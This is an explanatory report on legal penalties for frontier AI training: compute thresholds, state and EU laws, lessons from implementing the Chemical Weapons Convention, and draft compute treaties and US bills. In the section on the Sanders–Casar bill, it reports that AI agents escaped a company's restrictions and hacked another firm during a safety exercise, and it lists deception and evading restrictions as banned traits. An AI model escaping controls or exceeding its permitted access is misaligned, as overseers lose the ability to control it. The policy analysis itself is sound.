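# Domestic criminal and civil penalties for unlicensed frontier AI training

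## What a compute limit is and what the law punishes now

A compute limit is a legal ceiling on the computing power that a person or company may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Above the ceiling, the law either forbids training or requires a licence. States can agree to such a limit in a treaty, and drafts of such treaties exist, but enforcing it against a company normally requires a national statute with penalties. No country appears to have a statute that penalises anyone for the size of a training run. Several jurisdictions have laws that fine the developers of large models for other failings, and anyone drafting a compute limit will probably start from the definitions in those laws.

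### Training runs and how to count them

A training run turns data into a working model. The model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with more or less arbitrary values. The developer's computers pass data through it, usually text cut into fragments called tokens. They measure how badly the model predicts what comes next and adjust the weights to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Developers then usually train the model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning).

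All of this is arithmetic, which makes it countable. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, engineers have a rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. Compute can also be estimated from the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed. If real training achieves 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 chips need about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 10,000 chips need more than nine months.

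The legal thresholds count the total operations used in a training run, not operations per second. The two are easy to confuse. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, defines FLOPs as operations per second. A drafter who copied that definition would limit the speed of machines instead of the size of training runs.

Legislators like FLOP counts partly because a developer can calculate them before training starts. California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider, among other things, whether people can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. A FLOP count meets the first criterion well but the second less well, because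 the developer and the owner of the chips hold the records.

The compute count is also only a proxy for what a model can do. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's, but the European Commission may apply the stricter duties to other models based on their test results, number of users, scalability or access to tools.

Under SB 53, the compute total includes the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have the same rule. It prevents developers from avoiding the limit by stopping a run just short of it and calling the rest of the work something else.

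### Caps, licences and reporting duties

Imagine a developer that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a country whose threshold is 10^26.

If the threshold is an outright cap, a run above it is unlawful whatever precautions the developer takes, and no official can approve it. If the law requires a licence, the run is unlawful unless a regulator has approved it beforehand, and the regulator can refuse, attach conditions or later withdraw approval. If the law imposes only a reporting duty, the developer can go ahead with the run but must tell the government about it, and breaks the law only by failing to do so. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 took this last approach. It set the threshold at 10^26 and, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, required reports on models above it.

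The difference between a reporting requirement and a cap matters for penalties. A developer that forgot to report can file late and still give the government the information it wanted, but fining a developer that exceeded a cap does not remove the model it has already trained.

In 2023, OpenAI publicly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS. Some US bills would require a licence, but the laws that states have passed do not.

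### Sanctions, proof and fault

For an administrative sanction, an agency finds the breach and sets the penalty itself, usually subject to appeal. New York's Department of Financial Services, for instance, will be able to charge a developer $1,000 for each day it goes without a required filing. For a civil sanction, the government generally has to sue, as California's Attorney General must do to collect a fine under SB 53. A criminal sanction requires a prosecution and a conviction, and it is the only one of the three that can include a prison sentence as punishment. Under the US Export Control Reform Act, an exporter who wilfully ships controlled AI chips abroad without a licence can go to prison. Statutes do not always use these labels in the same way. The RAISE Act calls New York's daily charge a civil penalty, though it is administrative by the definition here, so it is safer to classify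 a sanction by who decides and on what proof than by its label.

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. In an ordinary US civil case, the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not, and agencies generally use it too. A third standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, falls between the two. SB 53 uses both civil standards in its section on whistleblowers. An employee must show by a preponderance that a protected disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. If power bills and chip records made it 70 per cent likely that a data centre had exceeded a compute limit of 10^26 FLOP, a government could win a civil penalty but should lose a prosecution.

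Criminal offences usually also require a mental element, which concerns what the accused knew, intended or ignored. Suppose a training run uses 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP when the limit is 10^26. A research chief who ordered the run knowing it would exceed the limit acted intentionally. One who read an engineer's warning that it might exceed the limit and continued anyway was reckless, and one who never had anyone calculate the total was negligent. Under strict liability, mental state is irrelevant, so even a developer that counted carefully and made an honest mistake is liable.

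Existing AI laws set fairly low requirements for proof and fault. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers that break the rules "intentionally or negligently". The American state laws don't specify a mental element, such as intent or negligence, for failing to publish a document, though they exempt false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

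### The laws as they stand in October 2026

Three US states and the European Union have laws aimed at the developers of the largest models. California's has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first such law to require independent safety audits. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid system in which the EU member states and the Commission share enforcement. The Commission fines providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks), while *Article 99* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) leaves most other penalties to the member states. The copy of the same article at activeMind.legal gives the maximum penalty for the AI practices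 that the Act bans outright.

| Law | Compute threshold | Duties that carry a penalty | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish reports on new models; report serious incidents; make no false statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | Attorney General, by civil suit | 1 January 2026 |
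| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | As in California, plus a disclosure statement on file before developing, deploying or operating a model | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | Attorney General, by civil suit; Department of Financial Services for the statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | Attorney General, by civil suit; state emergency management agency for the statement | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
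| EU AI Act, Article 101 | None for the basic duties; 10^25 FLOP for the stricter ones | Meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models; answer the Commission's requests; give it access for evaluation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | None | Stay out of the banned AI practices | For companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | Member states | 2 August 2025 |

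Older summaries of the RAISE Act give outdated fines of $10 million and $30 million. Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. California's legislature had earlier cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Illinois's law takes effect in stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules in 2027 and the safety framework and audit a year later.

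### What these laws leave alone

None of the provisions in the five rows makes a training run unlawful because of its size. A developer could train a model with 10^28 FLOP, publish and follow its framework, report its incidents, and owe California no penalty. The offences are failures of disclosure, risk management or audit, and the sanctions are monetary. None of the state acts contains a prison term for training, and neither does Article 101. Article 99 tells each member state to set its own rules on penalties, so a reader assessing one of those countries must also read its statute.

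The nearest thing to a penalty for training without permission is the penalty in New York and Illinois for failing to file a disclosure statement. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without one. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and neither act lets the agency reject it because the planned model is dangerous, so the requirement is registration rather than licensing. A developer that ignored it for a whole year would owe $365,000, plus its unpaid share of the agency's costs. Both penalty clauses refer to a "large frontier model", a term that neither act defines. A court could probably repair that in a civil case, but in a criminal statute the gap would help the defence.

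All three states also fine large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. If a company promised in its framework not to train past some point without certain safeguards, and then broke that promise, the Attorney General would have grounds to sue. But the company would have set that limit itself and can change it. The acts require only that it publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

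The state fines of $1 million and $3 million also apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory funded by investors could pass 10^26 FLOP with almost no revenue. It would still have to publish a report on each new model and report each serious incident to the state, but it could skip both without risking these fines. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. A revenue threshold may be a sensible way to spare small firms in a transparency law, but a compute limit could hardly use one, because the size of a training run does not depend on the developer's revenue.

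Europe's fines can be much larger. Above €500 million in turnover, the percentage in Article 101 sets the maximum fine instead of the fixed sum, so a company with €10 billion in turnover risks up to €300 million. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. But those duties depend on a model being placed on the market. The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, interprets the Act as regulating only models placed on the EU market. A compute limit has to apply earlier, during training.

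Neither Britain nor China appears to penalize unlicensed frontier AI training. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for a comprehensive one. The Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July 2026, which the South China Morning Post reported on that month, govern humanlike AI services, not the size of training runs.

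### Promises without penalties

The US government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework under which companies may give the government access to models before release, and a CSIS report stresses that participation is voluntary. The report also describes a binding step from that month, an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, but did not restrict training. The administration wants Congress to override state AI laws, so even the modest fines in the table may not last.

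The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (September 2026), but Congress did not pass it and it has no legal force, so no prosecutor can charge anyone under it.

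A signatory that breaks the accord's commitments could still be penalized indirectly under SB 53, which requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it incorporates national standards and industry best practice. A company that copied the commitments into its framework and then ignored them could owe California up to $1 million per violation.

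## Turning a treaty ban into national law

Unlike the White House accord, a treaty has legal force, but it binds only the states that join it, not the companies and people inside them. If a country joins a treaty against large training runs but passes no law of its own, and a company there conducts such a run, the government is in breach and other governments can protest or impose sanctions. Prosecutors there cannot charge the company or its chief executive, however, because no statute makes the run an offence.

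### Why a treaty makes nobody a criminal

Countries differ in whether a treaty needs legislation before it takes effect in domestic law. In Britain, a treaty does not change anyone's domestic legal duties until Parliament passes an act. The US Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but the Supreme Court confirmed in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that courts can directly apply only "self-executing" treaties, those that operate without further legislation. In the Netherlands, a sufficiently clear treaty provision can bind people once the treaty is in force and published by the government.

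Even a Dutch court would struggle to convict anyone on the strength of a treaty alone, because treaties addressed to states rarely specify who can commit the offence, what mental element it requires, or how long the sentence may be. Long-standing principles of criminal law also require that the act was punishable when the accused did it, and forbid a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time.

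The best example of a treaty ban carried into national law is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. It bans chemical weapons and requires its 193 member states to punish private offenders. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers it. *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note by the OPCW's Director-General, states that the Convention "is not self-executing", so each member has to give it effect in national law.

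### What Article VII requires

Article VII, paragraph 1(a), of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to prohibit natural persons (human beings) and legal persons (companies and other organisations) from doing anything that the treaty forbids the state itself to do. The ban must cover the state's whole territory and any other place under its jurisdiction, and the state must back it with penal legislation. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the article in full.

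Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars each member state from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. The model law that officials prepared in 1996 turned this into a list beginning "No person shall" and copied the treaty's verbs almost word for word. It added "own" and "possess" to help governments prosecute terrorists.

The OPCW note accepts either criminal or administrative sanctions as "penal", and the Convention sets no minimum penalty. Officials who circulated the model law advised only that penalties should be severe enough to deter, and mentioned that some countries' drafts already included life imprisonment. A state that chose fines could therefore claim to have met the wording. If negotiators want a compute treaty to require prison terms, they will have to write that in.

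Paragraph 1(b) requires a state not to permit any forbidden activity in any place under its control, which can include land outside its borders, such as territory its army occupies. Nicholas Sims, an international relations scholar at the London School of Economics, argued that "not permit" requires a government to act as well as abstain. He concluded in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) that a ban without enforcement falls short of the duty.

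Under paragraph 1(c), the state must extend its penal law to its nationals wherever they are. This duty covers only natural persons, so a member may punish its companies for what they do abroad but need not. If a compute treaty used the same wording, a company that moved its training run to a foreign data centre would fall outside the duty, but any engineers who were citizens of its home country would still be covered.

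Members must also help one another with legal proceedings, set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and other members, and tell the OPCW what laws and measures they have adopted. Article VI adds a duty to regulate civilian work with toxic chemicals, according to *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft such laws. The national authority needs legal powers for this, since companies do not have to answer an official's questions unless a statute requires it.

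Several early members went further and punished obstruction of inspections. The OPCW note lists offences such as refusing access to a site, disabling monitoring instruments and damaging inspectors' seals. Some states used administrative sanctions for minor cases. A compute law would need similar offences for falsifying chip inventories and tampering with cameras or power meters, because nobody could prove the main offence without accurate inventories and monitoring data.

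### The American and British statutes

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it came into force. The treaty required member states to pass a criminal statute, but Congress did not pass the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act until October 1998, about 18 months later, as part of a large spending bill. The Commerce Department issued its rules for industry at the end of 1999.

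The main offence is in section 229 of title 18, the part of the US Code that contains most federal crimes. No person, including a corporation, may knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer, receive, stockpile, retain, own, possess, use or threaten to use a chemical weapon. It is also an offence to assist or induce someone else to do any of these things, or to attempt or conspire to do them. The mental element, "knowingly", usually means in US law that the accused knew the relevant facts, not that they knew the law.

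The exemptions are narrow. Government agencies and people with official authorisation may hold a chemical weapon pending its destruction, and an innocent person may seize or destroy one in an emergency. The definition of a chemical weapon protects ordinary activity more than these exemptions do, because it excludes a toxic chemical that someone intends for a peaceful purpose, such as farming, medicine or research, and has in a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

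Under Section 229A, a court can impose a fine, imprisonment for any term of years, or both. If someone dies as a result of the violation, the sentence is death or life imprisonment. The Attorney General can also bring a civil case, with or without a prosecution, and obtain up to $100,000 for each violation proved by a preponderance of the evidence. A convicted offender must also repay what the government spent on seizing and destroying the material. A compute statute could copy this combination of criminal and civil penalties, but with a much higher civil maximum, since $100,000 is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

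Britain's Chemical Weapons Act received royal assent on 3 April 1996, the month before the government ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and came into force on 16 September. Section 2 forbids using, developing, producing, possessing or transferring chemical weapons, or making military preparations to use them, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The accused has a defence if they can prove they had no reason to suspect that the object was a chemical weapon. In England and Wales, prosecutors need the Attorney General's consent to bring the charge. The act also requires a government licence to make or use the most dangerous listed chemicals.

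Section 37 of the act applies it to people in public service as to everyone else. According to Sims, this clause came out of a public consultation in 1995, and its supporters wanted to stop defence scientists, soldiers and ministers from ever pleading government service as an excuse. They pointed to Australian and Canadian acts that already bound the state. Whether the law binds people in public service will also be a question when a government orders a training run for itself.

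Sims also cited the charges that British prosecutors had brought under the act after police reported traces of ricin, a plant poison, in a north London flat. But later laboratory tests found no ricin, and the trial in 2005 ended with one conviction, for conspiracy to cause a public nuisance, and none under the Chemical Weapons Act. The act did lead to a conviction in 2010, when a court sentenced Ian Davison, a white supremacist who had made ricin at home, to ten years in prison.

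### *Bond v. United States*

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her friend Myrlinda Haynes was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic-based chemical from her employer and bought another toxic compound online. Over several months in 2006 and 2007, she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. Haynes usually noticed them, and her only injury was a minor thumb burn, which she rinsed with water.

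Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. They had a strong case under the wording of section 229, because the substances were toxic, she had used them to hurt someone, and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and received six years in prison.

In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously set aside Bond's chemical weapons conviction. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, reasoned that American states normally prosecute local assaults, so Congress must say clearly if it means to make them federal crimes. He found that a general definition taken from an arms control treaty was not clear enough. The other three justices thought that the statute plainly covered Bond but that Congress had no constitutional power to apply it to her.

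The breadth came from the Convention, which covers every toxic chemical not intended for a permitted purpose, so that nobody can evade the ban by inventing a new poison. Sims had urged countries to write that whole definition into national law. The definition makes sense between states, because no government would accuse another of breaking an arms treaty over a minor injury such as a burnt thumb. However, a prosecutor may well use a statute with the same wording in such a case, and a court may then narrow the statute in ways its drafters did not foresee.

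*Bond* had a limited effect on section 229. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Martin Kimber, who had scattered mercury in an Albany hospital, and distinguished his attack from Bond's private feud. The Supreme Court majority in *Bond* also left in place *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which allows Congress to implement a valid treaty through laws it might otherwise lack the power to pass.

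For a compute limit, the main prohibition should be safe from this problem, because nobody can exceed 10^26 FLOP with household items and a numerical threshold is clearer than a test based on purpose. The related offences are riskier. A statute that punished anyone who "assists in any way", or who possesses or uses a forbidden model, could reach an electrician, a cloud company's accountant or a customer with a chatbot subscription. An American drafter should also rely expressly on Congress's power over interstate commerce. The government had given up that argument in Bond's case, and it is much stronger for industrial computing than for putting poison on a doorknob.

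### How many states passed the laws

The table combines the 1998 note, the figures in Sims and four annual reports: OPCW (2021), OPCW (2022), OPCW (2024) and OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

| Date | Member states | Reported measures or legislation | Laws that OPCW staff counted as complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | 119 | 40 (34%) | 26 (22%) |
| End of 2001 | about 145 | 59 (41%) | not given |
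| February 2003 | 150 | 82 (55%) | 42 (28%) |
| 2021 | 193 | 158 (82%) | 118 (61%) |
| 2022 | 193 | 158 (82%) | 122 (63%) |
| 2024 | 193 | 164 (85%) | 128 (66%) |
| 31 July 2025 | 193 | 166 (86%) | 130 (67%) |

The rows are not all comparable. Until 2003 the third column counts states that had told the OPCW about any measures, while the later rows count states that reported legislation. The test for a complete law also changed in 2013 and has since consisted of seven "initial measures": definitions, controls on chemicals and their transfer, prohibitions, penalties, application to nationals abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a national authority.

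The recent figures also depend on what governments report about themselves. For the 2025 report, 136 states answered the OPCW's questionnaire, and staff generally left the others' status unchanged. Only 9 of the 27 states with no reported legislation replied. The OPCW checks some of this, since 159 states have submitted the text of at least some of their measures. But a complete statute is not evidence of enforcement, and a state can pass one and still violate the treaty itself.

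Twenty-eight years after the Convention came into force, 63 of its 193 members still lacked a complete law, though 192 had named a national authority. Governments can usually create an office by executive decision, but a criminal statute has to pass the legislature. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of members with complete laws rose by three a year. At that pace, the rest would need about 21 years.

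Most of the explanations are mundane. CBW Events, writing about the sister treaty on biological weapons, cites competition for parliamentary time and a lack of resources for enforcement. Governments told the OPCW about staff turnover, poor record-keeping and a shortage of technical expertise. Some countries keep all their criminal offences in a single penal code, and the treaty's long definitions fit badly there. Motivation probably matters too, since a country with no chemical industry can easily regard implementing the treaty as paperwork. A country without large data centres might regard a compute law the same way.

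### The deadline of 2005

By 2003 the OPCW's members had recognised that reminders were not enough. That October they adopted the *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003). In it, they asked states without laws to set out steps and target dates, offered them help with drafting, and set the annual conference of November 2005 as the deadline for everyone.

According to a US diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, India and Iran threatened to block the plan. The negotiators settled on a text that called it "imperative" for members to meet their obligations by the deadline and said the 2005 conference would decide on "appropriate measures, if necessary". That wording left open whether a state that missed the deadline would face any consequence.

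A state that still had not legislated faced no serious consequences. The 2005 conference adopted OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action* (2005), which reaffirmed the duty to legislate, and efforts to persuade states continued. The plan did make a neglected clause a regular agenda item, with regular published counts of the states that had legislated and lawyers who would review draft laws on request. Its effect on those counts is hard to isolate, because the UN Security Council imposed an overlapping duty six months after the plan began.

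Drafting help has since become routine. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) offers sample clauses for the seven initial measures, as illustrations rather than a model law. In 2024–25 the OPCW hosted four decision-makers from one country to persuade them that their draft bill mattered. A compute treaty could have sample statutes ready on the day it opened for signature, so that states could at least not use a lack of drafting expertise as an excuse for failing to legislate.

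### Legislation by order of the Security Council

The UN Security Council imposed a similar duty through Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every UN member, including states that have never joined the relevant treaties. Each state must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against any non-state actor that makes, acquires, possesses, transfers or uses nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must also maintain export controls, with criminal or civil penalties for breaking them.

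The resolution's appeal is its speed, because a single vote required every state to legislate without waiting for ratifications. But it leaves penalties to each state, as Article VII does, and its committee reviews national reports without punishing states that fall behind. It is also narrower than the chemical weapons treaty, which covers governments as well as private actors. The resolution covers only people and organisations acting without a state's lawful authority, so it does not apply to a government's own programme or the contractors who work on it. Both systems now operate in parallel, and the OPCW's Director-General reports to its Executive Council every year on the organisation's part in countering terrorism, most recently in OPCW (2026).

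A resolution of this kind on AI training could bind countries that stayed out of a treaty and might otherwise host training runs for foreign companies. It could not replace agreement between the United States and China, since either can veto such a resolution.

### What the compute treaty drafts require

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the figure in California's law. 100,000 H100 chips working at 40 per cent of full speed would pass that limit in about seven hours. The limit for post-training, the further training of an existing model, is 10^23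 FLOP.

Anyone may train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and the ban at 10^24, a developer's government must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing. Clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents must sit in declared and monitored facilities. A forbidden run on an unmonitored cluster would therefore be very slow, since 16 H100s at full speed need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* repeats these thresholds.

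Article IV of the draft obliges each state to "ban and prohibit" training above the limits and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do it. A state that discovers such a run must halt and report it. Unlike the CWC, which refers to "enacting penal legislation", the article does not mention penalties. A government could satisfy the wording without setting any penalties, by making large runs unlawful and giving an agency the power to cut off the electricity.

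The only explicit penalty clause, in Article IX, covers research rather than training. Each state must have an agency that can penalise people and organisations that conduct "Restricted Research", such as work on more efficient training methods or better AI chips. The penalties must be proportionate and strong enough to deter, and the state must pass or amend statutes to allow them. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that the penalties may need to be severe, and cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

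Read literally, the draft requires states to penalize a researcher who publishes a more efficient training method, but not an executive who orders an ordinary run of 10^25 FLOP, unless the run also involves restricted research. The gap is probably an oversight, since the whole draft depends on the training ban, and the drafters may have assumed that states would punish what they had promised to prohibit. Two decades of OPCW figures suggest that this assumption is risky. The draft is more exact about employees who report a forbidden run. States must prohibit retaliation against them, and any contract that forbids them to speak is void.

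Several provisions would also cause trouble if a legislature copied them directly into a criminal statute, as the 1996 model law copied the CWC. Article II contains a presumption that anyone who trains above the limits without permission aims to create superintelligence. Between governments, this avoids arguments about motives. In an American criminal trial, however, a conclusive presumption about the defendant's intent would violate due process, as the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). A smaller problem is that the commentary describes the post-training limit as applying to models that predate the agreement, while the definition also covers later models, a discrepancy that a defence lawyer would use.

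The thresholds can also change. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the draft's technical body can change them immediately for thirty days, after which the change needs the governing council's approval. It would be unfair to convict a company of exceeding a threshold that its own country's law has not yet adopted or published. Countries have faced the same problem with the Chemical Weapons Convention, because its members have amended its list of chemicals and national laws have had to follow. The usual solution is a statute that lets a minister or agency update the figure by regulation and publish the date it takes effect. The OPCW's seven initial measures include a legal basis for such regulations.

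*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training thresholds as MIRI's draft but a different approval rule. It lets a developer proceed if the international agency does not respond within 30 days of a report, though the agency can extend that period. MIRI's draft requires written approval, so a developer who receives no response may not proceed. An implementing law would have to settle which rule applied before a prosecutor could prove that a training run lacked permission.

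*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a shorter treaty text, written while Miotti worked at the AI company Conjecture. It too sets the ban at 10^24 FLOP, and it requires regulation of systems above 10^21 FLOP. States commit to take "appropriate measures" for enforcement, to investigate credible threats and to impose their own regulations on developers. None of the substantive articles requires states to use criminal law or impose any other penalty.

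Miotti's ban is also wider than MIRI's, covering the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the limit. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. If a legislature put "no person shall" in front of Miotti's list, the statute would make millions of chatbot users offenders and invite courts to read it narrowly, as the Supreme Court read section 229 in *Bond*. MIRI's draft avoids this by letting people keep using existing models and restricting only further large-scale training.

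Neither draft follows Article VII in requiring states to apply their criminal law to nationals who train models abroad, and neither sets a date by which national penalties must exist. The missing date may matter most, because MIRI's draft gives states 120 days from its entry into force to find their large chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. Eighteen months after the chemical weapons treaty came into force, two-thirds of its members had reported nothing, and the United States had only just passed its act. A compute treaty could avoid that delay by requiring each state to have its penal law in force before it ratifies, a stricter sequence than even Britain followed in 1996.

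## Bills that would punish training or require a licence

A bill in the US Congress would threaten people with prison over large training runs, a penalty that MIRI's draft treaty leaves out. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. A milder bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would fine companies heavily for releasing a large model without taking part in government testing.

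### From company promises to a criminal offence

The sponsors began their case for the bill with recent accidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders's office, described how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet in July 2026 and worked together to break the company's restrictions. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called a safety exercise, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

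The announcement also quoted promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if they could no longer operate their technology safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. The bill would take away the choice companies have under the state laws to rewrite such promises.

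### Superintelligence and its precursors

The permanent ban covers artificial superintelligence, and the sponsors narrowed their description of it in the three weeks before introduction. Their first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described it as a system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also include a system that could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

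The change could decide a case, because a chatbot that wrote, translated and coded about as well as an ordinary person might have met the first test but would fail the second unless it was better than people at most things. It is unclear from either summary whether the comparison is with the average adult or the best specialist.

The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, who analysed the text for the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, counted six listed traits. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear,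 chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

According to Schlangen, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these traits, and using it inside the company counts as deploying it.

The ban on possession creates the same difficulty as Miotti's draft treaty. If a model with downloadable weights turned out to be good at hacking, everyone with a copy would possess a banned system. Most of them would not know this, so the bill's fault requirement would probably protect them from prison.

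### The pause and the licences that follow

The bill includes a temporary pause on advanced AI. According to The Standard, the House version generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, and the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. Because integer operations count, a developer could not avoid the limit by switching from floating-point arithmetic. The threshold is a tenth of California's, and ten thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of full speed would reach it in about 29 days.

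During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that had not already been released. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. That condition has no deadline, so a president who left posts empty, or a Congress that withheld the budget, could prolong the pause without a vote to extend it.

The ban on modification may also go further than the sponsors want. Developers routinely fine-tune released models to correct faults. A company that found its chatbot giving out instructions for making a nerve agent would apparently break the law by retraining it to refuse. An exception for small changes that only make a model safer would solve this, but the statute would need to cap the compute used for them so that nobody could disguise a large training run as a repair.

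Licensing would follow the pause. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before public deployment, Roll Call reported. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a requirement for government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

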